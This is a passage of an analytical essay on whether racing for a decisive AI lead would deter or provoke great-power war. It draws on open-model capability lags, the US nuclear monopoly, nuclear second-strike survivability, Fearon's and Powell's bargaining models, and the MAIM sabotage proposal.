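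Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute gives the simulation result less weight because it has fewer such tests.

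Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes two later results, from the autumn, that are less favorable to the followers.

| Published | What the testers compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026, AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
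| October 2026, Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ from row to row, so the table shouldn't be read as a trend, but all of the lags are well under two years. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable, and a seven-month lead makes it about 3.4 times as capable.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on tests with private questions as on public tests. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. According to the same analysis, private tests can also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model scores worse than it should. American laboratories also have unreleased models, which could make the true gap larger.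 A Chinese company might be keeping its best model to itself, which would make the gap smaller, though the closed Chinese models on Epoch's list in May were no better than Kimi K2.6.

The American companies also lead in direct comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome. It set a record for open models but could not reach the hardest stages of the attack and was well behind the leading American systems.

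A lag in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which matters a great deal if the plan is to employ millions of artificial researchers. More chips let a country run more copies, but so do cheaper models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developer's listed price. Prices are an imperfect guide to computing power, but a country that is behind could afford to run a great many copies if its models cost about a forty-fifth as much.

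Finally, a follower may be close behind only because the leader allows it. A company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a practice known as distillation, and learn from what the leader publishes. If the American laboratories stopped selling access to their best systems and guarded them closely, as Aschenbrenner wanted, the gap might widen quickly. The measured lags come from an open commercial race, so they are weak evidence about a secret government one.

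### Four years with the only bomb

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

The American nuclear monopoly brought some benefits. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped to end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. Afterwards the United States could bring most of its soldiers home and still promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. The Soviet Union did not attack, but no one knows whether it would have done so if the United States had not had the bomb.

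On most other matters, the United States did not get its way despite its atomic monopoly. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Moscow's support. That June, Soviet forces closed the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these particular planes could not carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air for almost a year until Stalin lifted the blockade. Stalin would hardly have begun the blockade if he had feared instant ruin. But he avoided shooting down the transport planes, so he may have feared war enough to limit how far he went.

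The United States also tried a bargain much like the one Aschenbrenner proposes. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere and helped countries with peaceful uses. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused and chose to build its own bomb, because the plan would have required it to accept inspectors and abandon its programme while the Americans still had their weapons.

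The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years, after a war that had killed more than 20 million of its people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, and other spies passed on the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The Americans found out about the test in Kazakhstan because weather aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive dust from it. Even then, as the Modern War Institute essay recounts, some senior officials did not want to believe that the monopoly was over, and their colleagues had to bring them more evidence.

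The essay points out that nobody is likely to have such a filter for superintelligence. A new model leaves no dust to detect, and its own makers may disagree for months about what it can do. A leader could therefore keep making demands after losing its advantage, or a rival could ignore a real advantage because it saw no sign of one. In the second case, Wohlforth's mechanism would fail.

Supporters of a decisive lead can fairly reply that the American monopoly was in a single weapon, and that the United States had only nine of them in the middle of 1946 and about fifty in the middle of 1948. It could not have disarmed or occupied the Soviet Union. American leaders also chose to hold back. Winter-Levy says they did not want to start another war and did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. A country with superintelligence would have many new weapons, perhaps including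 some that could disarm a rival without killing millions, and it might use them more readily. The monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is therefore a poor guide to what a much broader lead could achieve, though it is a better guide to how long one would last, because model weights are easier to steal than the design of a bomb and much easier to put to use.

### What AI would have to find

Once both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, the size of each mattered less than whether enough weapons would survive an attack to strike back. Strategists call this second-strike capability. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) credits nuclear deterrence with a central role in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

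Nuclear deterrence also limits premise 2. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, and Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at a thousand times the size of North Korea's. The two allies still cannot make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. Even if AI made the United States fifty times richer than Russia, it would still have to worry about losing Chicago in a nuclear war.

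An AI lead would therefore put its holder beyond challenge only if it removed that worry. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official on technology and security, considered whether it could in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), and think it unlikely. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to destroy all the other side's weapons, cut the communications used to order their launch, or shoot down any weapons fired in return.

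Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar does not work through seawater, and modern boats are so quiet that they have run into each other. AI might find them by combining weak signals from sonar, the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, and the faint wake that radar satellites can sometimes detect on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow each boat.

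The defender has some cheap countermeasures. It can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where the attacker's drones would have trouble reaching them. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that, if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

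From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to respond. But even then, Winter-Levy says, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force at once.

Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks. An attacker usually cannot know exactly where a truck is, so it would have to bombard the whole area where the truck might be. AI could shrink that area by searching satellite images far faster than people can, and the attacker would then need fewer warheads. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, which gives the software plenty of pictures to learn from. The defender can respond in ways that mostly need no advanced AI, such as driving at night or under cloud, hanging nets over roads, building dummy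 trucks, and shooting down the satellites in a crisis.

Missile defence is harder still. The defender is the country that struck first, and it has less than half an hour to track and hit warheads travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound. AI could improve the tracking and help tell warheads from decoys, but the other side designs the decoys and can disguise its tests so that the software is trained on misleading data. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

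The last target is communications, where AI's skill at hacking makes the outcome hardest to predict. The American command system has more than 150 separate parts, and some nuclear powers have bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, which the target might take for the start of a war. Even cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

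### Six hundred warheads

A disarming attack would have to be almost perfect to destroy every warhead in a large nuclear arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead in an arsenal that size, which would be astonishing, six would survive on average. The chance that none survived would be 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.2 per cent.

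If the attacker also has a missile defence that stops 90 per cent of the warheads that survive, the average number that get through falls to 0.6, and the chance that none does rises to about 55 per cent. The attacker still has a 45 per cent chance of losing at least one city. To be 99 per cent sure of losing none, with the same defence, it would have to destroy each warhead with a probability of about 0.9998.

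These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, but in reality warheads are grouped together. If the 600 were on 60 submarines and trucks with ten each, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each vehicle, six warheads would still survive on average. But the attacker would have a 55 per cent chance of destroying them all, even without missile defence, and when it failed, at least ten would be left. Grouping therefore makes complete success more likely, but it also means that more warheads survive on average when an attack fails, which is one reason to spread weapons out.

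A single mistake can also undermine many strikes at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the defender has fooled the whole tracking system, perhaps with decoys that the AI has learned to identify as real weapons, the chance of complete success is at most 95 per cent, however accurate the missiles are. Fearon's main objection is similar. Nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's nuclear forces, so even a superintelligent adviser would have to estimate the odds from models and simulations. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's weapons with complete certainty. Most presidents would want to know the basis for that certainty.

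*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, concedes more about what the technology could do but comes to a similar conclusion. It holds that a large technological lead could make a disarming attack possible, but not certain enough of success to justify the risk. It also suggests that the leader could instead weaken its rival by small steps, none of which seems worth a nuclear war. Military planners have worried about such tactics since the Cold War. These tactics would let an AI leader gain a good deal, but would not make it safe from retaliation if it went too far.

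Experts disagree about whether anything short of completely disarming a nuclear rival matters. Most academic theorists of deterrence think it doesn't, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. American governments, however, have long seen a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and believe an enemy will take American threats more seriously if it knows the United States would lose only two. If they are right, AI could give the leader a real advantage in a crisis well before it could disarm anyone. But the leader would still risk losing two cities, and would presumably bargain with that risk in mind.

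### Could a large enough lead still do it?

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a disarming attack has always been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks the sceptics treat this economic problem as a technical one. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar and laser satellites over every ocean and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from an attack on nuclear forces from millions to tens of thousands and make a government more willing to order one. The follower could build more missiles, but each would cost more than the leader spent to defeat it.

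This is the best argument for premise 2, because it explains how better AI turns into hardware. Its numbers are less convincing. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Production accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of their spending, and research and office costs make up the rest. If AI made the research and office work free but didn't change production costs, rockets would cost about a third to a half as much as before. For the cost of rockets to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to drop by two thirds or more. Pimpale thinks they would, since much of the price of a component covers design and testing. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

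Even a tenfold fall in the cost of interceptors might not be enough. In his illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, and the advantage shifts to the defender when the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the other side could still add decoys for much less. A very rich leader might pay for the defense anyway, but its rival would see it deploying the satellites and interceptors and have years to respond.

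Speed is the harder problem for the sceptics. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the sensors would have gained a century of progress at the earlier pace, while the United States would still be receiving submarines designed to stay hidden for decades. Navies cannot replace their fleets that quickly. Countermeasures work only if the defender has time to adopt them, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a sudden jump in AI "could really change the calculus".

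They add that some advances would be invisible. A rival would notice millions of new sensors in the sea, but not a better program for reading data that the leader already collects. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that leads in the contest between hiding and finding will be "fleeting and hard to assess in real time". For a few months a leader might be able to find almost every weapon its rival has. To use that advantage, it would have to risk its cities on an untested system before the rival moved its trucks.

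Fearon thinks AI would matter more in smaller wars. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. Whoever first learns to use AI well in battle might take or hold territory that a nuclear-armed opponent would not fight a nuclear war over. He guesses that on balance AI will help defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. If so, an American lead might make Taiwan easier to protect, and a Chinese lead might not make it much easier to invade. That would be a valuable advantage for the United States, but for the past thirty years the country has had a similar military edge, and China has been willing to test it.

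## Whether the attempt to win the lead would provoke attack

A government seeking a decisive lead in AI must get through a period in which its rivals can see the lead coming and can still try to prevent it. Premise 1 is that democracies could get through this period without provoking a major war. The main danger is a preventive attack, which a state launches because it expects to be weaker later.

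### Fear of the peace to come

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. If one has an 80 per cent chance of winning, they could divide whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the puzzle of why governments fight anyway and applies James Fearon's 1995 answer to AI.

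Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why sensible governments fail to reach such settlements. First, they hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. Second, even when neither side misjudges anything, a state that does not expect its rival's promises to last may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. China would face this commitment problem with Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference.

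In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded, because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of the Russian army. Even if Russia never attacked, it would soon be able to push harder in the Balkans, which might break up Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia had good reason to promise restraint, but such a promise would have been worthless. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, though Fearon does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia.

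China would face a similar prospect if the United States were about to win a decisive lead. Even if its leaders believed that Amodei and Aschenbrenner are sincere and that no American president would ever invade, they could still find the terms they would later face intolerable. Under Amodei's version, they would have to stop competing with the democracies, and AI would help Chinese citizens get around the censors.

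### When an attack pays

Fearon's model shows how large a shift in power has to be to provoke an attack. Suppose everything in dispute between two states is worth 1 a year. The declining state would win a war now with probability q₁ and a war next year or later with probability q₂. It values a gain next year at δ times the same gain this year, and a war costs it c. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on.

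A payment of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1−δ), so attacking now is worth

q₁/(1−δ) − c.

If the declining state waits, the rising one can try to buy it off, but the most it can offer this year is everything in dispute, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state will leave it only as much as it could get by fighting at that point. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[q₂/(1−δ) − c].

The declining state attacks if attacking is worth more than waiting. Rearranging the terms gives the condition

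[δ/(1−δ)](q₁−q₂) > (1−q₁) + c(1−δ).

The left side is the bargaining power the state would lose in later years, and the right side is what it would give up by fighting immediately: the better share it could have had this year and the benefit of delaying the losses from a war.

Let δ be 0.9, c be 0.4 and q₁ be 0.5. Everything in dispute is then worth 10 in total, and attacking now is worth 5 − 0.4 = 4.6.

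| Chance of winning a war later | Most that waiting is worth | Value of attacking now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.69 | 4.6 | Wait |
| 44% | 4.60 | 4.6 | Either |
| 30% | 3.34 | 4.6 | Attack |
| 5% | 1.09 | 4.6 | Attack |

A state that has an even chance of winning a war now will tolerate a fall to 45 per cent, but it will attack if it expects a fall to 5 per cent. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a lead big enough to cause the larger fall. The more decisive a rival expects the lead to be, the stronger its motive to stop that lead, so any evidence for premise 2 that reaches Beijing counts against premise 1.

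The model leaves out a good deal. It has only two states, each of which acts like a single person and cares only about the average result. They agree about the odds, power shifts in one step, and a war settles everything permanently. The model also assumes that war does little damage. The loss of 0.4 is only 4 per cent of everything at stake, and a nuclear war would destroy far more.

If the cost of war rises above 4, or 40 per cent of everything at stake, the declining state no longer gains by attacking, even in the last row of the table. It would rather take what it can get for one year and lose the rest than fight. (The formula needs a small change once the cost passes 0.5, because the rising state cannot take more than everything.)

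In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) models how the destructiveness of war affects whether a declining state attacks. He assumes that war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute, and that power shifts against one side by an amount Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ(1−d) > d. If war would destroy 10 per cent of the stakes, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. At 30 per cent, the shift has to exceed about 43 points, and at 50 per cent or more, no shift is large enough.

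Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack are the best reason to think premise 1 might be true. As long as both the United States and China have them, an all-out war between the two would surely destroy more than half of what either wants. Fearon adds that a declining state would not need to attack now if it could commit itself to fighting later instead of giving in. A nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack partly provides this commitment by making the threat of a later war more believable.

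But an attack on a data centre, or on the software inside it, would do the attacker much less harm than a nuclear war, and in both models that makes an attack attractive. The likelier danger is therefore sabotage that escalates even though its planners expected it to stay limited. China will also feel less protected by its nuclear weapons if it believes that American AI will soon be able to find them. In that case its deterrent may be gone in five years, and it has a reason to act before then.

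Powell finds that war comes from large shifts in power that happen quickly. If China's chance of winning a war fell by 45 points in one year and war would destroy 10 per cent of the stakes, Powell's condition for an attack would be met. If the same fall took nine years, each year's loss would be 5 points, well below the threshold of 11, and the two governments could adjust their bargain gradually. An intelligence explosion would bring the whole change within a year or less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a paper by Sarah Kreps, who thinks that building AGI faster could make the rivalry more stable by bringing clarity sooner. That would shorten the anxious period, but it would also speed up the shift in power, which on Powell's reasoning makes war more likely.

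Powell describes another cause of war, which doesn't require a shift in power. A state may decide that staying armed forever would cost more than fighting once to remove the threat. An AI race that cost both countries hundreds of billions of dollars a year could lead one of them to that conclusion even if neither pulled ahead.

### What governments have done before

States have often attacked a rival's weapons programme before it could succeed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges.

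None of those targets belonged to a country that already had nuclear weapons. Governments held back when the target was a stronger state. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. The United States also did not attack the Soviet programme during its four-year nuclear monopoly, although a Soviet bomb was bound to deprive it of a great advantage. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, they will not bomb American data centres.

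These cases are somewhat reassuring, but the prospect of a Chinese bomb in 1964 did not threaten the United States with permanent helplessness, which some forecasts of superintelligence predict for the loser. The weaker side also had less to fear from waiting, because it could expect to build the same weapon a few years later. Aschenbrenner thinks that this time a state a few months behind might never catch up. He concedes in a footnote that everyone will have strong incentives to strike first by disabling the enemy's computing clusters, and he treats this as one more reason to hurry and to guard American clusters well. If the incentive is as strong as he says, he also needs to explain why an American sprint would not provoke the attack. His main answer is an offer that the United States would make near the end.

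### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes a strategy based on that incentive. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They opposed a government project to win what they called a strategic monopoly on power, because such a project assumes that rivals will accept lasting inferiority when they could act to prevent it. They also argued that rivals would have reason to act whether or not they expected the project to succeed, since a project that lost control of its AI would endanger them too.

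*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short piece for TIME, describes an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If every major power knows that the others will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, no government will make one. The piece compares this with the Cold War, when the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence, and predicts that MAIM will become the normal state of affairs as governments recognise the stakes. A state might begin by spying, then covertly sabotage a rival's training runs, and bomb the data centres only if milder methods failed.

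According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the three men think governments should keep this arrangement stable by talking to each other, verifying what they are told, preparing their means of sabotage, watching each other's progress, and building data centres in the countryside, where an attack would not kill civilians.

MAIM assumes the same motive for attack as Fearon's model and adds that the rising state can foresee it. A government that is sure its rivals would sabotage it has little reason to race, so the rivals never have to attack. Premise 1 would still be false, since no country could win a decisive lead. Any peace would come from a balance between the powers, as Waltz thought it did in the Cold War.

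Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose only some kinds of lead. Their strategy also has the United States and its allies keep an advantage in AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Much therefore depends on how a rival tells an advantage from a bid for monopoly. Hendrycks told the same outlet that taking the advantage too far could itself cause a war. If China had no AI chips at all, it might invade Taiwan to stop the United States from benefiting from the factories there.

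Fearon describes a similar problem with land that is itself a source of military power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Taiwan's chip factories are a source of power in the same way, and China could narrow the gap by capturing them intact or simply by destroying them. Amodei wants to cut off China's access to chips before the lead is won, when China could still attack the factories.

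### Could sabotage work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized MAIM soon after it appeared, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They objected, among other things, that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM in the magazine AI Frontiers, replies that they mistake self-defence for aggression. It argues that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival threatening sabotage is trying to keep some balance.

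This may be right ethically, but stability depends on how the attacked government reacts. The argument that China had acted in self-defence would probably not calm an American president whose country had just lost a $50 billion data centre to Chinese missiles. Chinese leaders know this, so a threat of violent sabotage may be hard to believe. A threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe, and carrying it out is much less likely to start a war. But covert sabotage is also less likely to work, since a company can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Iran repaired its enrichment plant after Stuxnet and later installed many more centrifuges.

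MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because a state can protect itself by striking first and stopping its rival's project. In the Cold War, each side held fire because the other would still have destroyed it after a first strike. Under MAIM, a government that is unsure whether a rival's project has gone too far has a reason to act early. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how this could spiral, with each side considering attacking first because it suspects that the other is about to attack its computers.

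Both governments would also need to know which activity would provoke an attack. One natural threshold is the moment when AI begins to do the research that improves AI, but there may never be such a moment, because the work is passing gradually from people to machines. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new models. If Washington thought the threshold was full automation and Beijing thought it was half, the United States could cross Beijing's threshold without knowing it.

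Defenders of MAIM can answer most of these objections by pointing out that they did not create the situation. If rivals really would sabotage a bid for dominance, everyone is safer knowing this in advance and agreeing on which targets and methods are tolerable. That is a reasonable argument for talking about sabotage, but it does not show that the threat would work.

In later work for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller draw on what calmed the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. They want to deter attacks by making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep operating after one. In Fearon's model, resilience lowers a rival's chance of success now as well as later. If China had only a 10 per cent chance today and a 5 per cent chance next year, attacking would be worth 0.6 and waiting up to 1.09, so it would wait. This approach is close to the opposite of MAIM, which works only if data centres remain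 vulnerable. Resilience would take time to build, though, and a rival that saw the defences going up might want to attack before they were finished.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr shares the worry behind MAIM, noting that great powers facing a threat of this size have sometimes started preventive wars. He proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats. Restraint and assurances are both subject to the commitment problem, but a country can build resilience without relying on anyone's promise, so resilience looks the most dependable of the three.

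### The Manhattan Trap

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose to deter a race, whereas Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify racing also give states reason not to race. One assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, put survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. The case for racing needs both, because racing is worth the danger only if the winner gains that advantage, and rivals would not be racing if their governments didn't think this way.

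If both assumptions are true, China will see an American project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" as examples of what would alarm it. They think China might try a limited cyber or conventional attack, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war and might not escalate. They consider three ways the United States might race without this risk, and think each fails.

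China might not attack if it had not realized how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win. The United States might also keep its progress secret. This would be very hard, since Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and outsiders can monitor power use, construction and the movements of researchers. China might also refrain from attacking because it thought it could win, but that requires a close race, in which the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

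Spying does not solve this problem either, because the lead disappears if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

The argument is strong, but its first exception is broader than Katzke and Futerman allow. Washington could race as insurance, thinking that China is not interested in superintelligence today but will be in three years, and hoping to finish before then. Awareness is also a matter of degree. Beijing might spend heavily on AI without believing that an American breakthrough would leave it helpless. In that case the United States could gain some lead without being attacked, although it would be relying on China to underrate the technology.

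Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each would do best to race whatever the other did. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country that puts the chance of the other holding back at p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1−p) from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above one in nine. With these payoffs, inspections could be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

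That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If being the only one to hold back means falling permanently under the other's power, and this counts as −100, a country should hold back only if it is about 93 per cent sure that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman themselves treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, and in one of their examples mistrust leads the United States to build superintelligence. It believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it does not. They would reply that a race makes war and loss of control so likely that it is nearly as bad as surrender, which would lower the required confidence again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could bring countries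 to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner would value an American victory at far more than 2, and mutual restraint at less than 10 because he does not expect it to last. If winning alone is the best outcome for each side, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma after all.

Whether inspectors could tell if a country was holding back is partly a practical matter. Katzke and Futerman use a test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Arms control works best when a technology's military form looks different from its civilian form and is not integrated into the wider economy, so that inspectors can check it without learning other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects meet this test, though AI in general does not, because such projects would need the very largest data centres. They admit that this would change if training could be spread over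 many sites or needed much less computing power. The claim that these projects meet the test is also doubtful because companies develop their most advanced models and serve their customers with the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings.

### Power that nobody can count

The rival states Wohlforth describes could count American aircraft carriers, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can look at the same evidence and each conclude that they are ahead. One may enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has broken into its networks.

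The AI Frontiers critique of MAIM gives several reasons why spies might not do much better. They can see chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no visible trace. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly surprised senior American officials, even though the United States had by then been watching Chinese AI for about ten years. Progress may come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is also spread over many companies and sites, at least a dozen of them in the United States. A spy close enough to judge a rival's progress is usually close enough to steal it, so monitoring a project looks much like trying to steal from it.

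Mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or it might miss a real breakthrough until it was too late to respond.

Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War shows how this kind of ignorance can lead to fighting. In early 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. He had much better intelligence than the Russians, and knew how far the Japanese army had improved. Japan was willing to settle and might have gained by explaining its strength, but the Russians would not have believed a mere claim, and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

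A country with a lead in AI would often be in Japan's position, because its most useful capabilities would be the hardest to demonstrate. To prove that it had found a way into China's military networks, for example, it would have to show how, and China would then fix the vulnerability.

This is a problem for the argument that a lead brings peace. While the United States is still pulling ahead, it is safer if China does not know how far ahead it is, since a rival that saw a decisive lead coming would have reason to attack. Once the lead is secure, China has to see it clearly, or Wohlforth's reason for peace no longer applies. The United States would therefore have to hide its strength until its lead was secure and then reveal it convincingly, without being entirely sure when it had reached that point.

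A demonstration might solve the problem, as the bombing of Hiroshima did in 1945. An AI leader could publish a string of scientific discoveries or, more alarmingly, switch off a rival's radar for an hour. But openness does not always help. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If better information convinced Beijing that Washington really was seeking a permanent advantage, Beijing would have a stronger motive to attack.

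### How Beijing reads American aims

Much of this depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and their public statements are only a rough guide to that. In July 2025, the month Trump's AI Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang warned at a Shanghai conference that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and proposed an international body for cooperation on it. The *Global Times* complaint in September 2026 about Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" went further. It was about a proposal to slow AI down, which suggests how Beijing might view a programme to speed it up for military superiority.

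Chinese strategists have also written about "asymmetric strategic stability", according to Katzke and Futerman. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, but it does not need as many if each country remains vulnerable to the other. An American lead that seemed likely to end this mutual vulnerability would threaten the basis of Chinese security, whatever the United States said about its intentions.

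Rendall and colleagues nevertheless judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and conclude that the United States should avoid provoking an unnecessary race. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, is more suspicious. It argues that China knows it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. The two judgements may be compatible, because a country that is behind would probably favour international limits whether it wanted safety or time to catch up. Neither judgement suggests that China is now preparing to attack anyone's data centres.

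The defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers assumes that Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. If they are less alert, the danger is smaller for now, but Fearon's model suggests that even a weak belief in AI's importance can create a motive to attack. Suppose Beijing gives some probability to the forecast that AI will cut its chance of winning a later war from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, and otherwise expects no change. With the earlier numbers, an attack is worthwhile once that probability passes about 13 per cent. If the cost of war is 3 instead of 0.4, the threshold rises to about 44 per cent. Chinese leaders who doubted the forecasts would be unlikely to risk anything as damaging as a war over them, but they might well approve a cyberattack.

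Katzke and Futerman also cite a wargame about the race to advanced AI, reported by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in October 2024. Players whose countries were falling behind regularly went to war. They apparently felt justified because no treaty protected their independence once the leader used its AI. This shows that the motive occurs to people who are not thinking about formal models. But players can start a war without suffering real destruction, and they have to accept that the technology will be transformative, which a real government might doubt.

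### Making the offer early

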